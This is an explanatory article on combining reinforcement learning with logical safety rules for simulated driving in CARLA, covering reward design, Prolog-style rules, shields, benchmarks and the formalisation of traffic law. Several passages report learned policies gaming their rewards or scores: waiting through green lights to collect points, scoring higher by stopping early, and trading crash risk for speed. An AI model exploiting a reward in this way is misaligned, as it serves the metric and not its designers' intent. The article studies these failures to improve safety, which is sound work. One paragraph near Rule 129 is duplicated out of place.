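# Symbolic reasoning with deep reinforcement learning for safe driving in the CARLA simulator

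## What do written rules add to a car that learns by trial and error?

Neuro-symbolic reinforcement learning for driving combines a neural network that learns to drive by trial and error with logical rules, written by people, about what is safe or lawful on the road. The network learns through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Researchers train and test many of these systems in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic, where crashes are harmless.

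### Reinforcement learning at a crosswalk

*Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah, 2026) describes a CARLA simulation in which a car drives toward a crosswalk partly hidden by a parked van. The ego vehicle, the car the program controls, has a dashboard camera. Each greyscale image from the camera is a *state*, the information the program has at that instant. The *action* is a number between −1 and 1 that sets the brake or throttle; the program does not control steering. After each action, the simulator advances one time step and the program receives a *reward*. The reward grows with speed, but it falls with the square of the speed divided by the distance to the pedestrian. It falls further on a collision and slightly for abrupt changes of speed. The *policy* is the function that maps states to actions, here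 a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the total reward over a drive.

The program maximises the expected *discounted return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Later rewards therefore usually count for less in the total. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah, 2023) sets γ to 0.95 for a car that learns when to change lanes on a simulated motorway. At that setting, a collision 20 steps ahead counts about 36% as much as an immediate one, and a collision 100 steps ahead counts 0.6% as much.

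Two algorithms are common in this literature. One is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one network design to play seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen. For every available action a in state s, the network estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The program then takes the action with the highest estimate. To improve the estimates, the algorithm compares Q(s, a) with the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference. It stores past steps and learns from random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too similar for it to learn much from them. The network has one output per action, so DQN suits small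 sets of actions, such as keep lane, go left and go right.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly and works well with continuous commands such as throttle. The network outputs action probabilities. After a batch of driving, the algorithm estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result in that state. It then makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. Repeated updates on the same batch can change the policy so much that it performs badly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) therefore maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A), where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. If braking had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well, raising that probability past 0.12 does not increase the objective any further. On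 seven simulated robot tasks, this version averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without the clip, the average was −0.39.

Both algorithms are *model-free*, meaning they learn from experience without building a model of how the traffic responds. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers on reinforcement learning in CARLA and reports that more than 80% use model-free methods. A model-free learner can find out that a manoeuvre ends in a crash only by trying it or something similar.

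### Bad actions and badly written rewards

A car that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes. DQN usually explores by choosing a random action with probability ε and the action it estimates to be best the rest of the time. Mnih and colleagues trained it on Atari games, where random actions do no harm. They started with ε at 1, so every action was random, and lowered it to 0.1 over a million frames. Sharifi and colleagues started at 0.1 on an 840-metre stretch of motorway. A trained agent covers that distance in roughly 600 steps, so a full run early in training would include about 60 random lane choices at motorway speed. They give safety during exploration as a main reason why this kind of learning has stayed in simulators.

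The other problem remains after training. A policy maximises the reward as written, which may not be what its designer meant. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a tractor on a two-lane road. Each second it earns 0.1 points for every metre per second of speed, and a collision leaves it with −100 points and ends the drive. If only the next 30 seconds count and rewards aren't discounted, following at 10 metres per second earns 30 points, while passing and then driving at 20 earns 60. If the pass succeeds with probability p, its expected return is 60p − 100(1 − p), which is more than 30 whenever p is above 0.8125. The best policy under this reward therefore overtakes at any crash risk below 18.75%. Nobody chose that threshold, which follows from the weights on speed and collisions. The designer would need a penalty of about 30 million points to make the policy refuse a pass that fails once in a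 million attempts.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of calculation to published reward functions. Of the nine it could evaluate, seven give a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. By the paper's rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine would score a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old above staying parked. One of the nine comes from a racing game, where the comparison is unfair. More recently, *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a reward with +10 for reaching the destination and −5 for a collision. On those two terms alone, a car that crashed on 60% of its trips and completed the rest would still outscore a parked one.

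Knox and colleagues discuss the usual objection to raising the collision penalty, which is that a car that still drives badly may correctly find that standing still scores best, and then never learn to do better. They suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. That seems sensible, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a plain collision penalty gives a drive that nearly hits someone the same score as a careful one, so designers add terms for things like the time left before an impact. Each added term needs a weight, and all eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably.

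Tuning of this sort probably catches obvious failures, such as a policy that drives in circles to collect points for progress, but it can miss subtler ones. Sharifi and colleagues also set their reward weights by trial and error. Their collision penalty shrinks from 100 at the start of the road to 20 at its end, while the penalty for every lane change is 5, so a crash in the last few metres is penalised as much as four lane changes.

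### Rules in first-order logic

A written rule can state a condition outright, with no exchange rate against speed. The systems described so far write theirs in first-order logic. A *predicate* is a statement about the scene that can be true or false, such as OnCrosswalk(P), where P is a variable that can stand for any object. (Some systems also allow a predicate to be true to a degree.) Rules usually take the form of a *Horn clause*, which is one conclusion followed by the conditions that must all hold for it. The sign ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". Asodia and colleagues use this rule for pedestrians:

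```
safe2(X) :- Vehicle(X), Pedestrian(P), OnCrosswalk(P).
```

If X is a vehicle and a pedestrian P is on the crosswalk, the rule prioritises safety for X. The name safe2 is a little misleading, since safe2 holds when the scene requires caution, not when it is safe.

Now a scene. The car's vision software picks out the ego vehicle, a van, a pedestrian called Ann on the sidewalk and another called Ben on the crosswalk. That gives five facts that matter here: Vehicle(ego), Vehicle(van), Pedestrian(ann), Pedestrian(ben) and OnCrosswalk(ben). To settle whether safe2(ego) holds, an engine in the style of Prolog, the logic programming language that Sharifi and colleagues use, goes through the conditions in order:

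1. It sets X to ego and finds Vehicle(ego) among the facts.
2. For Pedestrian(P) it tries Ann. It then needs OnCrosswalk(ann), finds neither that fact nor a rule that would yield it, and backs up.
3. It tries Ben. Pedestrian(ben) and OnCrosswalk(ben) are both facts, so safe2(ego) follows.

Anyone can check this derivation by hand, which is much of the appeal, and checking it also reveals the rule's faults. Nothing in the rule connects P to X, so safe2(van) follows too, although the van is parked. A pedestrian on a side-street crosswalk would also trigger the rule if the camera picked them up.

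Horn clauses alone cannot prove that something is false. Logic programs therefore use *negation as failure*, which means a program may infer not-P if every possible proof of P fails (Clark, 1978, *Negation as Failure*). Sharifi and colleagues define a free road this way, with the rule `front_is_free :- not(front_is_busy)`. The programmer only has to list what is there, because the engine treats everything else as absent. But this depends on the closed-world assumption, which "requires that everything relevant about the world is known to the agent" (*5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an online textbook at artint.info).

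A street does not meet that requirement. If Ben is behind the van, the camera loses sight of him, the fact OnCrosswalk(ben) drops out, and safe2(ego) fails. A rule that allows speed whenever the engine cannot prove that someone is on the crosswalk would then let the car accelerate toward him. When Ben steps out, one new fact reverses the conclusion, perhaps too late to brake. Asodia and colleagues address this with a separate predicate, IsClear(A), which the vision software must assert before two of the rules that favour speed can apply at a crosswalk. They also add rules that call for caution when a vehicle hides the crosswalk. This is better than relying on a missing fact, but someone still has to decide, without help from logic, when the software may call a crosswalk clear.

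### Where the rules go

Learning and rules are worth combining because they tend to fail in different places. A trained network can cope with traffic that nobody listed in advance, whereas traditional rule-based driving handles rare combinations of events poorly, according to Delavari and colleagues. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe learned robot policies as hard to interpret and unreliable outside the conditions of their training, with no guarantee of safe behaviour. An engineer can read a rule, test it, and change it without redesigning the learning algorithm. Formal rules can also express requirements that stretch over time, such as staying behind the line until the light turns green, which are awkward to put into a reward. But a rule covers only the situations its author thought of, and any guarantee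 it gives holds only if its inputs are correct.

Engineers have put rules into driving systems at four points, and the choice of point decides which of these problems the rules can touch.

Written rules can filter the actions a car is allowed to choose. In the motorway system of Sharifi and colleagues, a left lane change is available only when `left_is_valid` and `left_is_safe` both hold, and even when the car explores at random, it picks only from the permitted actions. A component that checks actions in this way is called a *shield*. Behind the tractor, a rule against passing without a clear oncoming lane would remove that manoeuvre from the car's options, regardless of the 30 extra points.

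Rules that shape the reward don't block any action, so the car can still crash while it learns. Asodia and colleagues use their confidence in rules like safe2 to weight the safety and efficiency terms at each moment, so that caution brings relatively more reward while someone is crossing. The arithmetic from the tractor example still applies, but with weights that suit the scene better.

The same system also gives the policy network a long vector alongside the visual features. This vector encodes relations such as "the crosswalk is below this pedestrian in the image", and it gives pedestrians on the road or crosswalk twice the weight of those on the sidewalk. These symbols may make the relevant facts easier to learn from, but they are not rules, and nothing forces the network to act on them.

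The last place to apply rules is the final command of a driver whose training is over. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a *safety guard*, a module that checks each command just before it reaches the vehicle and replaces any that breaks a rule with the nearest safe one. The network needs no retraining, and engineers can trace every intervention to the rule behind it. Because this kind of guard is added after training, it doesn't make exploration safer, and the network learns nothing from its corrections.

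## How does CARLA train and score a learning driver?

CARLA, short for Car Learning to Act, simulates a town full of traffic and lets an outside program drive one of the cars. In *CARLA* (2017), Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues explained that they built the simulator because most research groups cannot afford to run even one robotic car, and because some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage.

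### The simulated town

The simulator runs on Unreal Engine 4, a video game engine that supplies its graphics and physics. The first release had two towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road, plus 16 vehicle models, 50 pedestrian models and 18 combinations of weather and light. The other cars keep to their lanes and obey traffic lights and speed limits. Pedestrians tend to use sidewalks and marked crossings but can cross the road anywhere. If a car hits a pedestrian, the simulator deletes the pedestrian and soon adds another elsewhere.

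CARLA has grown a lot since then. Town 13, a newer map, covers 100 square kilometres, according to *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026). Delavari and colleagues describe vehicle physics that includes wheel friction, suspension and centre of mass, and sensors that include radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Fail2Drive* still uses CARLA 0.9.15, although CARLA's developers released version 0.10.0 in December 2024, using the newer Unreal Engine 5. The public leaderboard that ranks driving programs has separate version numbers, and the developers list 2.1 as the latest.

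### One step of training

CARLA has two halves. A server runs the town, and a client runs the driving program. The first reinforcement learning agent in CARLA, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained with an algorithm called A3C, went through this loop ten million times:

1. The server sends an observation. This agent received the two latest camera images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, along with its speed, its distance to the goal, its collision damage so far and an instruction such as "turn left".
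2. The network picks an action, which consists of steering between −1 and 1, and throttle and brake between 0 and 1.
3. The server advances the town by one tick, about a tenth of a second here. Every car and pedestrian moves.
4. The client computes the reward from what changed.
5. If the car has reached its goal, hit something or run out of time, the server resets it to a new starting point.

The reward in step 4 was:

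```
r = 1000·Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo
```

Here Δd is the progress toward the goal in kilometres since the last tick, Δv is the change in speed in kilometres per hour, and Δc is the change in collision damage. Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the sidewalk and the opposite lane, as fractions from 0 to 1. One metre of progress therefore earns one point. A car that drives fully onto the sidewalk loses two points once, however long it stays there, because the formula penalises only the change in overlap. It gets the two points back when it leaves. Two metres of progress offset the penalty, which may partly explain why the trained agent drove onto the sidewalk so often.

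Resets limit how much a car can learn. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRL* that a reset takes up to 60 seconds on the newer leaderboard's software. They wrote a separate version for training that avoids reloading the town each time, which let them collect ten million steps and train on them in 32 hours on one graphics processor.

### Sensor input and privileged state

The client can also request what researchers call *privileged state*, which is information no real car could get directly, such as the exact position and outline of every vehicle and pedestrian, or the correct label for every pixel in the image. This makes training easier because the network doesn't have to learn to identify objects from sensor data. It also helps researchers find out whether a bad decision came from an error in perception or in choosing an action.

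This difference matters a lot for a safety claim, though. In the crosswalk scene from the previous section, the parked van hid Ben from the camera, so the system lost the fact OnCrosswalk(ben). The simulator's own list of pedestrians still includes Ben, so a car whose rule uses that list would brake every time, even for someone its camera could not see. Such a test can show that the rule is good, but not that a car with cameras would be safe, because on a road the vision software has to supply the facts.

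The public leaderboard therefore bans privileged state. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* allows a car up to eight cameras, two lidars and four radars, plus a satellite positioning receiver, a motion sensor and a speedometer. A second track adds a detailed map. The organisers reject entries that use the simulator's internal data and ban the teams that submit them. Most of the reinforcement learning drivers discussed below would not qualify.

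### The 2017 comparison

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used their new simulator to compare three kinds of driver. The first was a *modular pipeline*, in which one network labelled the road and obstacles in the image, hand-written rules chose between following the road, turning, crossing an intersection and stopping, and a standard controller moved the wheel and pedals. The second learned by imitation from about 14 hours of recorded driving, 80% of it by an automated driver with access to privileged state and the rest by a human. The third was the A3C agent, whose ten million steps equal about 12 days of non-stop driving.

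Each driver attempted four tasks, from driving straight on an empty road to navigating among cars and pedestrians. The table gives the percentage of successful trips, first in the training town and then in a new one, both under the weather used in training.

| Task | Modular pipeline | Imitation learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 98 / 92 | 95 / 97 | 89 / 74 |
| One turn | 82 / 61 | 89 / 59 | 34 / 12 |
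| Navigation, empty streets | 80 / 24 | 86 / 40 | 14 / 3 |
| Navigation with traffic | 77 / 24 | 83 / 38 | 7 / 2 |

Even these numbers overstate how well the cars drove, because a trip counted as a success if the car reached its goal within the time it would take to drive the best route at 10 kilometres per hour. Collisions did not end the trip, and the cars could ignore traffic lights. In the training town with traffic, the reinforcement learning agent hit another car every 0.58 kilometres on average, compared with every 16.4 for the modular pipeline. It did much better with pedestrians, hitting one every 17.8 kilometres, compared with every 18.9 for the pipeline and every 6.35 for the imitation learner.

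The comparison is out of date as a judgement of reinforcement learning. Dosovitskiy and colleagues noted that ten million steps was little training by the standards of the field, and that they could not run the usual search for good training settings. They also trained the imitation learner, but not the reinforcement learner, with varied images and random dropout of network units, two standard aids to generalisation.

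### The driving score

Later tests count infractions. CARLA's main metric, the *driving score*, is R × P for each route, where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a penalty multiplier that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. The overall score is the average over all routes, up to a maximum of 100.

The formula for P changed in March 2025. Leaderboard 2.0 multiplied P by a factor for each infraction, so running two red lights gave P = 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Leaderboard 2.1 uses P = 1 / (1 + Σ c × n), where n is the number of infractions of one kind and c is that kind's coefficient. The older values come from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*.

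| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Staying stuck in a scenario for four minutes | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | down to 0.70 | up to 0.40 |

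CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* omits the last three rows but otherwise has the same factors as 2.0. In every version, distance driven off the road adds nothing to the score.

A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40), or 38.1, under version 2.1. Under 2.0 it scored 80 × 0.60 × 0.70, or 33.6. The two formulas give nearly the same score for a single infraction, but the difference grows with more infractions. Running ten red lights left a car with 3% of its points under the old formula and leaves it with 20% under the new one.

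CARLA's organisers changed the scoring formula because teams had found that a car could score higher by stopping early. For example, a car that hit another vehicle once in every fifth of the route scored 14.4 under version 2.0 if it stopped after 40% of the route, but 7.8 if it drove to the end. Under version 2.1, it would score 16.7 for stopping at that point and 22.2 for finishing.

The driving score doesn't measure safety under either formula. For example, a car that has driven 80% of a route without a fault might have to choose between stopping for good and finishing at some risk of hitting a pedestrian. Stopping scores 80, while finishing scores 100 if the car hits no one and 50 if it does, so finishing has the higher expected score whenever the risk is below 40%. This is the tractor problem from the previous section, but in the test instead of the reward. Judging whether a driver is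 safe requires looking at the collision counts.

### Reinforcement learning drivers after 2017

The roughly 100 papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed share little beyond the simulator. Besides DQN and PPO, many use deep deterministic policy gradient, in which one network outputs an exact command and a second estimates the return from that command. Some agents receive camera images, while others receive a map from above or the exact speeds and positions of nearby cars. Their actions also differ, from choosing manoeuvres to setting the throttle. Because the papers report different metrics, including success rate, collision rate and lane deviation, and test in different towns and traffic, even their success rates are often not comparable.

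Researchers often made learning easier by not training the policy directly on raw pixels. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2020) first trained an image network to predict *affordances*, facts that matter for driving such as the state of a traffic light, and then trained the policy on that network's internal features. Roach (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) learned with PPO from a privileged top-down map of the scene instead of camera images.

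Other agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next in a compressed, or latent, description of the scene. The policy can then practise on imagined drives, which take less computation than simulated ones. Think2Drive (2024) does this using privileged state. *InDRiVE* (2025) first trains its world model without any driving reward, by seeking out situations where the model's predictions disagree with one another. Between Town 1 and Town 2, which was unseen in training, its success rate fell from 76.5% to 75.0% on a straight route and from 75.4% to 70.9% on left turns. A rival curiosity-driven method fell from 68.7% to 45.2% on the straight route. The test has only four kinds of route, but InDRiVE's small drop is encouraging after the losses of 2017.

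Jaeger and colleagues made the clearest advance by simplifying the reward. Roach's reward adds up separate terms for speed, position and orientation, and hand-written rules set the target speed at each moment. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a car that stands still collects points. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some of the policies that Jaeger and colleagues trained with this reward learned to wait through the green light and collect more points at the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this but still approached green lights unusually slowly.

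Their own agent, CaRL, earns points only for covering the route. At each step the reward is the percentage of the route just completed, multiplied by a factor below 1 for every minor violation, such as speeding. A collision or a red light infraction ends the drive and also subtracts one point. The car can earn at most 100 points, so waiting cannot earn it more. This reward also trades off collisions against progress. A collision at the start loses the car nearly all the points it could have earned, but one with 1% of the route left loses it only two.

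CaRL's simple reward gives the policy less guidance than Roach's, and at first it did worse. With 256 driving steps per network update, Roach's reward led to a driving score of 34 and CaRL's to 21. With 1,024 steps per update, Roach's score fell to 2, because the policy learned not to drive on many routes, while CaRL's rose to 38. Large updates let researchers spread the work over many simulators at once. Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million steps to 300 million, which took a week on eight graphics processors, and the score rose from 31 to 64.

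They compared the result with other drivers on *longest6 v2*, a set of 36 routes that are each one to two kilometres long and contain 5 to 21 dangerous situations.

| Driver | How it works | Driving score | Route completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | hand-written rules | 73 | 100 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 64 | 82 |
| PlanT | imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96 |
| Roach | reinforcement learning | 22 | 77 |
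| Think2Drive | reinforcement learning | 7 | 39 |

CaRL collided with vehicles about 85% less often than Roach did, and with pedestrians about 98% less often. Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt Roach and Think2Drive from the published descriptions, so those two scores may be too low. Think2Drive seems better than its score of 7, since another team used it to record 10,000 clips of driving without infractions, although they discarded the drives that had any.

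All five drivers use privileged state, and the learned ones trained in the test towns. The rule-based PDM-Lite still ranked first, but it also reads from the simulator which dangerous situation is about to occur and its settings, which no real car can do. It has special rules for some of these situations. CaRL's remaining faults include missing motorway exits and getting hit from behind, which CARLA counts against the car in front.

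Reinforcement learning from sensors alone is harder. Raw2Drive (2025) attempts it with two world models. The first is trained on privileged state and then guides the second, which is trained on camera images.

### Bench2Drive

The leaderboard's own routes are seven to ten kilometres long and full of hazards, so for a while almost every driver failed. The winner of the 2024 challenge on the sensor track scored 6.9 out of 100, as MattRoweEAIF (2024) reported in *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!*. Scores that low make it hard to tell which driver is better, or at what.

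*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 220 routes, each about 150 metres long with one hazard. It covers 44 kinds of hazard, such as a car cutting in or a parked vehicle blocking the lane, with five routes for each kind in different towns and weather. It groups the results under five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. Short routes also reduce the effect of luck on the score. Under the old formula, a car that completed 90% of a long route got 90 points if it ran no red lights, 63 if it ran one and 44.1 if it ran two.

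Bench2Drive also reports a *success rate*, the share of routes that the car finishes in time with no infractions. This is far stricter than the 2017 definition, under which a car that scraped a parked van could still succeed by reaching its goal.

Scores have risen fast since the original paper, whose best driver had a driving score of 42.9 and a success rate of 30.7%. In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues re-ran eight drivers on all 220 routes for *Comfortably Stuck*. TFv6, which drives from sensors, reached a driving score of 94.5 and a success rate of 85.9%, but still failed 31 routes. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver with access to privileged state, reached 96.6 and 91.2%. CaRL, the only reinforcement learning driver of the eight, reached 81.8 and 57.3%. Jaeger and colleagues had trained it on only seven kinds of hazard, which may explain part of the gap.

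In the same paper, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found faults in the test. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides the driver's steering and steers towards the next point on the route. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, the score of UniAD, a well-known driver, fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while that of VAD, another driver, barely changed. A dummy driver that ignored its sensors and followed the route at 5 metres per second scored 48.6. Drivers in that range may therefore get much of their score from following the route rather than reacting to anything. The controller could affect only two of the eight drivers, and TFv6 and CaRL were not among them.

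The comfort score had a worse problem, since it mostly measured how long a car stood still. After Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the score, CaRL had the smoothest ride for its speed. They write that CaRL's reward has no comfort term, but Jaeger and colleagues describe a penalty for uncomfortable driving.

Bench2Drive tests drivers in the same towns where they train. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) compares this to a robotaxi that operates only in a mapped area. A high Bench2Drive score is therefore weak evidence that a driver can handle a new town, and even weaker evidence that it can handle a new kind of hazard.

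### SafeBench and Fail2Drive

SafeBench, which Xu, Ding and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates traffic situations in CARLA, some by searching for ways other road users could behave that are likely to make the tested car crash. Gerstenecker and colleagues object that benchmarks of this type mostly produce simple situations, focus on how other road users behave, and overlap with hazards that CARLA already includes.

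The Fail2Drive benchmark tests whether a driver has learned what an obstacle is or only what CARLA's usual obstacles look like. It has 100 pairs of short routes in Town 13. The first route in each pair contains a standard CARLA hazard. The second has the same road, starting point and traffic but changes one thing, such as replacing a crossing pedestrian with an animal or removing the warning sign from a construction site. Nobody may train on the altered routes. Since the rest of the scene stays the same, a drop in score from the first route to the second comes from the change.

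The benchmark reports this drop relative to the success rate on familiar routes. *BLUE* (2026) gives the formula as 100 × (altered − familiar) / familiar. SimLingo, a driver built on a vision-language model, succeeded on 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the altered ones, a drop of 30.6%. The average drop across seven learned drivers was 22.8%. CaRL was not among them, so the experiment doesn't show how a driver trained by reinforcement learning would perform on altered routes.

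Gerstenecker and colleagues sorted the changes into four groups and looked closely at the four best drivers. They measured the drop in performance with the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, which is low if either is low. The drivers mostly ignored harmless oddities, such as a crowd standing on the sidewalk. They also did fairly well when an unfamiliar object called for braking, with an average drop of 7.2%. The drop was 33.6% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and 53.6% when the situation called for behaviour that CARLA rarely demonstrates, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road.

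PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, yet its score at construction sites fell from 100 to 0 when the traffic cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained. In another test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a street printed on it. The scores of all four drivers fell from around 100 to 0, including that of TransFuser++, whose lidar measures distance and should detect a wall whatever is printed on it. When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo hit them in 87% of the runs, and often described them as a car or cyclist that it was following.

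Patiño Idarraga and colleagues chose Fail2Drive to test their safety guard. A rule such as "never drive into occupied space" would cover most of these cases, if the car could tell that the space was occupied. Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran a rule-based driver, an extended PDM-Lite, and its success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3% on the altered routes. But they had written its new rules for these scenarios and given it privileged state. The result shows that a car can solve the altered routes, but we can't learn much from it about how hand-written rules cope with unforeseen hazards.

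## Why are safety predicates hard to write by hand?

Fail2Drive adds rules to PDM-Lite for hazards designed in the same paper. Rules for public roads have to start from traffic law instead, which lawmakers write for people who can already drive and have common sense.

### Rule 129 as Horn clauses

Rule 129 of The Highway Code, the official guide for road users in England, Scotland and Wales, applies where two white lines run down the middle of the road and the one nearer to the driver is solid. Drivers must not cross or straddle that line, with two exceptions. They may cross it when it is safe and they need to enter adjoining premises or a side road. They may also cross it "if necessary, provided the road is clear", to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less.

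A Horn clause can only derive a conclusion, so "must not, unless" becomes a violation that holds when the program cannot prove a permission:

```
violation(X) :- solid_line_nearer(X), crosses_line(X), not(may_cross(X)).
```

Since commas mean "and", every "or" needs a clause of its own. Turning off the road takes two. The notes after the % signs mark words that still need a definition:

```
may_cross(X) :- safe(X),                 % safe?
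                needs_to_enter(X, P),    % needs?
                premises(P).
may_cross(X) :- safe(X), needs_to_enter(X, P), side_road(P).
```

Getting past something takes two more, plus a list of the slow traffic that the rule names:

Safety predicates are hard to write by hand because traffic rules often use terms they don't define precisely. For example, rule 129 of the UK Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line, if necessary and if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. The speed condition is easy to encode because it compares a measured speed with a fixed number. But the programmer must also decide when crossing is "necessary" and how much of the road must be empty for it to count as "clear".

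slow_kind(V) :- bicycle(V).
slow_kind(V) :- horse(V).
slow_kind(V) :- road_maintenance_vehicle(V).
```

These eight clauses already give some sensible answers. Suppose the tractor from the first section is moving at 8 mph beside a solid line. A tractor isn't on the list, so crossing the line to overtake it is a violation, as it is under Rule 129. If the tractor stops, the clause for stationary vehicles applies, and the car may pass if passing is necessary and the road is clear.

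The word "necessary" in Rule 129 is hard to encode. A van unloading in the lane and the last car in a queue at a red light are both stationary vehicles. Passing the van may be necessary, but passing the queue is not, so the program has to work out why each vehicle has stopped. It also has to decide how long to wait for the van to move, and Rule 129 doesn't specify a time.

A predicate for whether the road is clear to overtake needs a minimum clear distance. A car at 30 mph has to gain roughly 30 metres on a cyclist at 10 mph to get past and pull back in. That takes about 3.4 seconds, in which the car covers 45 metres. An oncoming car at 60 mph covers another 90 metres in that time, so the road has to be clear for about 135 metres. If the oncoming car is travelling at 30 mph, 90 metres is enough. The right distance therefore depends on the speed of a car that may not be in view yet.

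Negation as failure favours caution in the violation clause. But if "clear" meant only that the car had detected no oncoming vehicle, negation as failure would be as dangerous on a blind bend as at the crosswalk in the first section. Rule 127, on broken lines, avoids this problem by allowing drivers to cross only if they "can see the road is clear". Rule 129 requires only that the road be clear.

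Horn clauses also don't distinguish law from advice unless the programmer adds a label. According to the Highway Code's *Introduction*, "MUST" and "MUST NOT" mark legal requirements, and disobeying them is a criminal offence. Ignoring a "should" is not an offence in itself, although a court may use it as evidence of liability.

### Vague words and exceptions

Some of the vagueness in traffic law is deliberate, since it lets a court judge each case on its facts. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues encountered it when they worked with a carmaker and a law firm to encode German motorway rules (in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023). German drivers must "generally" keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front, even if it brakes suddenly, and nobody can list every exception that "generally"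 allows.

Westhofen and colleagues wrote each rule twice, once to detect clear compliance and once to detect clear violations. In their example, the first version requires a sufficient gap from any car outside a convoy. The second reports a violation only above 10 metres per second, since cars bunch up when a queue starts to move. A car that pulls away at 5 metres per second close behind another therefore counts as neither clear compliance nor a clear violation.

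This seems the right way to describe the law, but the car still has to act in those moments. A shield that blocks everything it cannot prove lawful may make the car hold up traffic, while one that blocks only proven violations will allow some driving that a court would punish.

Courts have defined some terms in traffic law. German law requires an overtaking vehicle to travel at a "substantially higher" speed than the one it passes, and a court had set the difference at 10 kilometres per hour for trucks. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) used the same number for cars in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* because they had nothing better.

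Exceptions also make safety predicates harder to write because they have exceptions of their own. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right lane and moving faster than the car to its left. German law forbids overtaking on the right, but allows it in a built-up area with several marked lanes. That exception doesn't apply if the road is a motorway, where overtaking on the right is allowed only in dense traffic.

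Esterle and colleagues handle exceptions by adding the negation of each one to the rule's conditions. Their ban applies if the car is not in a diverging lane, an acceleration lane or dense traffic, and is either outside a built-up area or on a motorway. The law also lets a car in a deceleration lane pass slow traffic at moderate speed, but the formula has no term for that, perhaps because dense traffic covers most such cases. They found no usable figure for dense traffic, so they defined it as at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres, a density at which traffic on a two-lane carriageway barely moves.

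### Numbers that depend on tyres and weather

Following distance looks like the easiest predicate to define, because physics supplies a formula. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use this one:

```
safe distance = v²/(2b) − u²/(2c) + v·t
```

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, b its strongest braking and t its reaction time, while u and c are the speed and strongest braking of the car in front. The first term is the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop. The second is the distance the other car needs, and the third is how far the ego vehicle travels before it starts to brake.

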